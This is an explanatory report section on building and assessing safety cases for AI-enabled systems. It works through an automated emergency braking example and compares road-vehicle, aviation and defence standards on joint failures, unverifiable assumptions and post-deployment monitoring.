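An assurance case, or safety case, sets out this reasoning in writing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the camera detector misses at most 12% of pedestrians at night". The evidence is a test in which the detector missed 12 of 200 pedestrians. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. In this case, the test pedestrians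 resemble those on the road, and there were enough of them that the whole 95% confidence interval, about 3% to 10%, is below 12%. If the test pedestrians were unusually easy to see, the claim may be false even though the evidence is accurate.

At the top is a claim about the whole system. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, word it generally: within its defined scope, the system achieves its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". For the braking example, the top claim might be that under its operating conditions the car brakes in time for people in its path, and does not brake hard for no reason with a lorry close behind. Suppose that the car brakes when two of the three detectors report an object, and that the carmaker has set a limit for each cause of failure. A short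 case could then rest on seven claims:

| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians by day and 12% at night | One component | 8 misses of 800 by day, 12 of 200 at night | A higher rate on recordings that another team chose and labelled |
| The predictor gives a wrong path for at most 6% of correctly labelled pedestrians | One component | 38 wrong paths of 950 | More driving at night, when it was wrong for 14 of 172 |
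| Two or more detectors miss the same pedestrian at most 1% of the time | The combination | 5 such pedestrians among 1,000, with all three sensors recording | Joint misses that the people labelling the test overlooked |
| The car stops needlessly in at most 0.1% of confusing situations | The combination | 1 needless stop in 6,000 | A common object, such as a metal plate, that both radar and lidar report as an obstacle |
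| The total delay before full braking never exceeds 500 milliseconds | The combination | Delays measured in crowded streets | A new function on the shared processor |
| The rule gives the intended decision for all 27 combinations of reports | The combining rule | A check of all 27 by hand | A combination in which a blinded camera counts as a vote against braking |
| These results apply to the versions in the car | Everything | Matching version numbers | Any retrained component |

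Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. Writing them down before the tests makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

The evidence for the third claim is too weak. Five joint misses among 1,000 pedestrians is a rate of 0.5%, half the limit, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.2%. If the carmaker doubled the test and found ten joint misses among 2,000 pedestrians, the interval would end at about 0.9% and the claim would hold. Multiplying the separate miss rates, which assumes that the misses are independent, would have given 0.118%, apparently far below the limit. If the carmaker relies on that figure, the assessor should require it to list independence in a separate row with its own evidence.

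The argument that links the seven claims to the top claim also needs checking. Together, the seven must cover every failure path found in the hazard analysis, and here they do not. In one scenario from that analysis, a pedestrian takes the car's slowing as an invitation to cross just as the rule releases the brakes, and no row in the table covers this. An assessor can find such gaps without test data by asking, for each loss scenario, which claim would be false if that scenario happened.

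### What the road-vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262 is the main standard for protecting people from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Part 9 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) contains a clause on dependent failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them. The standard distinguishes common cause failures, which result from a single event or root cause, from cascading failures, in which one element makes others fail (definitions repeated in the software company Ansys' manual, *ISO 26262 Definitions*).

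Two detectors may miss the same people because one company labelled both sets of training images. This looks like a common cause failure, but a carmaker could leave it out of its dependent-failure analysis and still say that it followed ISO 26262. Part 9 of the standard covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related E/E systems, including interaction of these systems", and "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems". A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian may be performing as well as its training allows, so the carmaker could argue that nothing has malfunctioned. Deciding which dependent failures to include is hard even for ordinary electronics. *Qualifying Dependent Failure Analysis Within ISO26262* (2018), a paper on semiconductors, calls it one of the main challenges in safety analysis.

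Missed pedestrians fit better under ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it applies to "intended functionalities where proper situational awareness is essential to safety" and where that awareness comes from sensors and processing algorithms. This covers the braking example but not an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. The assessor should check that the carmaker has counted misses under ISO 21448 for the detectors together as well as individually, because a team that works through the two standards separately may look for dependence only among malfunctions.

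The 2024 document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in the vehicle's AI elements, and interactions with AI elements outside the vehicle. It leaves much of the work on combinations of components to the developer. Hazard analysis and risk analysis are "beyond the scope of this document" because they belong to the engineering of the whole vehicle. ISO also considers the uses of AI too varied for detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, so the document gives principles for a "project-specific assurance argument", with an example structure for one AI system. If the carmaker treats each detector as a separate AI system, it could write a sound argument for each of the three without addressing joint misses.

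All three documents are in use, and two are changing, but an assessor cannot use the new versions yet. ISO's entry for the revision of Part 9 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* shows a second working draft, whose comment period closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still excludes nominal performance. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected the new edition in 2027, with the software requirements adapted to machine learning. For ISO/PAS 8800, an earlier plan for a second part ended in March 2026, and on 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for a full international standard in several parts. Part 1 of this standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is to define the terms and Part 2 is to set general requirements, with details for particular AI methods to follow.

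UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case. The third edition dates from March 2023 and covers products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The braking example has a driver, so it falls outside that description, although the carmaker could borrow the method. The standard gives developers lists of prompts, topics that the safety case should address. Its scope includes misleading sensor data and biased training data. But UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and calls for design teams to add items to the lists. A team that has answered every prompt may therefore still have missed a combination peculiar to its own product.

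An example safety case would help such teams. The UL 4600 committee was due to discuss proposals in April 2026 that included adding one as an annex, according to CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a meeting notice from the US consumer safety regulator. Some engineers already combine several standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for vehicles that drive themselves for all or part of a journey.

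### Aviation and defence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) builds its guidance around the "AI/ML constituent", the part of an aircraft system that contains the learned model. Engineers first write requirements for the system or subsystem and allocate some of them to the constituent. A later step verifies the "requirements allocated to the AI/ML constituent", and it tests for a joint failure only if someone has already written a requirement about it. Testing also depends on where the developer draws the constituent's boundary. If each detector were a separate constituent, the joint miss rate would be handled at the level of the system above them, but with all three in one constituent it could be among the allocated requirements.

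The guidance also distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from those of the constituent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that developers get no further guidance on defining either, and proposes a table format for both. When a system has several constituents, an assessor could use these tables to look for conditions that the system is supposed to handle but one constituent excludes. In the braking example, the car drives on public roads by day, but the camera supplier excludes a low sun ahead.

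EASA's rules are still proposals. A three-month consultation on the first of two stages opened in November 2025, according to the aviation news report *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (AIN, 2025). EASA still called the third issue of its guidance "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026).

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are late with their joint standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983/ED-324). In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supplier who claims to comply with ED-324 today can only mean a draft, so the assessor should ask which draft.

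The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, addresses combinations more directly. It includes a separate hazard analysis for systems of systems, meant to find hazards unique to the combination, but this analysis is optional and gets done only if the buyer asks for it. Kapusta and colleagues still took their definitions of hazard and risk from this standard in 2025. The systems-of-systems analysis suits a network of radars and missile batteries better than a car with one owner, but a carmaker could also use it to look for hazards unique to its combination of detectors.

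Kapusta and colleagues also describe how separate reviews can miss a problem that neither covers. A safety board might confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that altered camera images could make it move dangerously. The security team might test only the ordinary software for weaknesses. Both reviews would then find the robot acceptable. In the braking example, it would help the assessor to have one person read the reports on all three detectors side by side, which is often enough to notice that the same labelling company appears twice.

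The gap in the standards is partly due to a lack of knowledge. The National Academies found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components once they are part of a system or in operation. They say that methods for evaluating the whole system in use are largely undeveloped.

### Assumptions that nobody can check before deployment

Some of the most important claims in the safety case depend on assumptions about things the car has not encountered. For example, nobody can know beforehand whether the unusual objects used to test the novelty detector resemble those the car will encounter. Engineers can vary the number of unusual objects used in training and extrapolate the trend in the error rate, but the extrapolation also assumes this resemblance.

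The National Academies extend the point to components that recognise when the system has left its operating conditions. To train one, engineers collect examples of conditions outside the permitted range, such as fog, snow or an indoor car park, and try to surround the permitted range with them. If they forget smoke from a burning field, the component may treat a smoky road as normal. The National Academies find that the validity of learned components, particularly these two kinds of detector, depends on assumptions that "cannot be checked prior to deployment". They also find that current learned components fall short of the standards for safety-critical use, because the components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

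The National Academies' report does not rule out putting learned components in charge of dangerous systems, and it sets out how to engineer such systems. When an assumption can't be proved, an assessor can still ask the carmaker to limit the harm if it is false, and to detect quickly that it is false.

The carmaker could limit the system's operation at first and relax the limits as it gathers evidence. It could begin with the system connected to the sensors but not to the brakes, and compare its decisions with what drivers did. It could then allow braking only by day and below 40 km/h. At that speed, the car in the late-braking scenario would stop after about 14 metres, even with the full delay of 580 milliseconds, short of the child 19 metres away. These limits make the system less convenient, and they also restrict what the carmaker can learn. Driving by day provides no evidence about the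 camera detector at night, when it misses six times as many pedestrians, so the carmaker needs new evidence each time it relaxes a limit.

Monitoring does the second, provided that the carmaker sets the thresholds beforehand. For example, the novelty alarm went off for 85 of 100 unusual objects in the test. Reviewers could look through randomly saved recordings until they found 100 unusual objects on real roads, and the carmaker could agree to withdraw the system if the alarm missed 23 or more of them. If the alarm still caught 85% of such objects, it would miss that many by chance only about 2% of the time. If the true figure had dropped to 70%, the carmaker would withdraw the system in about 95% of cases.

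If one recording in 500 contains an unusual object, the reviewers have to watch about 50,000 recordings, which is more than 400 hours of video at 30 seconds each. A single confirmed case in which all three detectors missed someone in full view would contradict so much of the analysis that the carmaker should stop and investigate without waiting for a count. Even a good result applies only to the roads and period that the recordings cover, so Kapusta and colleagues make any declaration of assurance depend on continued checks, at regular intervals and after particular events.

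An assessor can also ask who did the testing. The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify the system, writing its own requirements for test data and collecting its own data. They also suggest having several teams write requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Such agreement calls for some caution, because in the experiment with 27 student programs, people who never spoke to each other left out the same cases. Disagreements may be more useful than agreement, because each one points to something that at least one team overlooked.

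### Signs of an inadequate analysis

An assessor with only a day can look for a few faults that are quick to find and hard to justify. The most common is probably a joint failure rate calculated by multiplying the components' separate failure rates. Wherever the analysis gives a very small probability that several components fail together, the assessor should ask for the recordings on which all of them ran and the number of joint failures. If the suppliers tested their detectors on different roads, there are no such recordings, and the small probability depends on an untested assumption that the components fail independently. Even if a test with a few thousand pedestrians finds no joint misses, by the rule of three it cannot support a claim of one joint miss in 100,000.

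If every scenario in the list begins with a broken sensor or a wrong output, the analysts have probably worked only from individual components. They would have missed scenarios in which no component fails, such as the car hitting a child because several acceptable delays add up, or a traffic light changing while a lorry hides it. A system of this kind nearly always has some scenarios like these, so a list without any suggests that nobody looked for them.

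Each supplier is responsible for its own detector, but someone must also be responsible for the rule that combines the detectors' reports, including the decision to brake on two reports out of three and what happens when one detector cannot provide a usable report. The assessor should ask for that person's name and whether the person is told about every update before it reaches the cars. If the answer is a committee, or the supplier of the most important detector, there may be no one who is really responsible for the rule. In the Tempe crash, Volvo's emergency braking was off partly because there was no rule for competing brake commands.

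Last, the assessor should compare the version numbers in the test reports with those in a car leaving the factory. If the camera detector is now version 4.2 and the joint-miss count is from version 4.1, the count is out of date, however small the supplier says the change was. The comparison may be impossible when another company hosts the model. Lee and colleagues warn that providers may update such models outside the system owner's control. A hospital that relies on such a model should either have a contract that requires notice of changes or run its own fixed set of test cases every day to detect them. An analysis with no plan for what to repeat after an update will soon be out of date.
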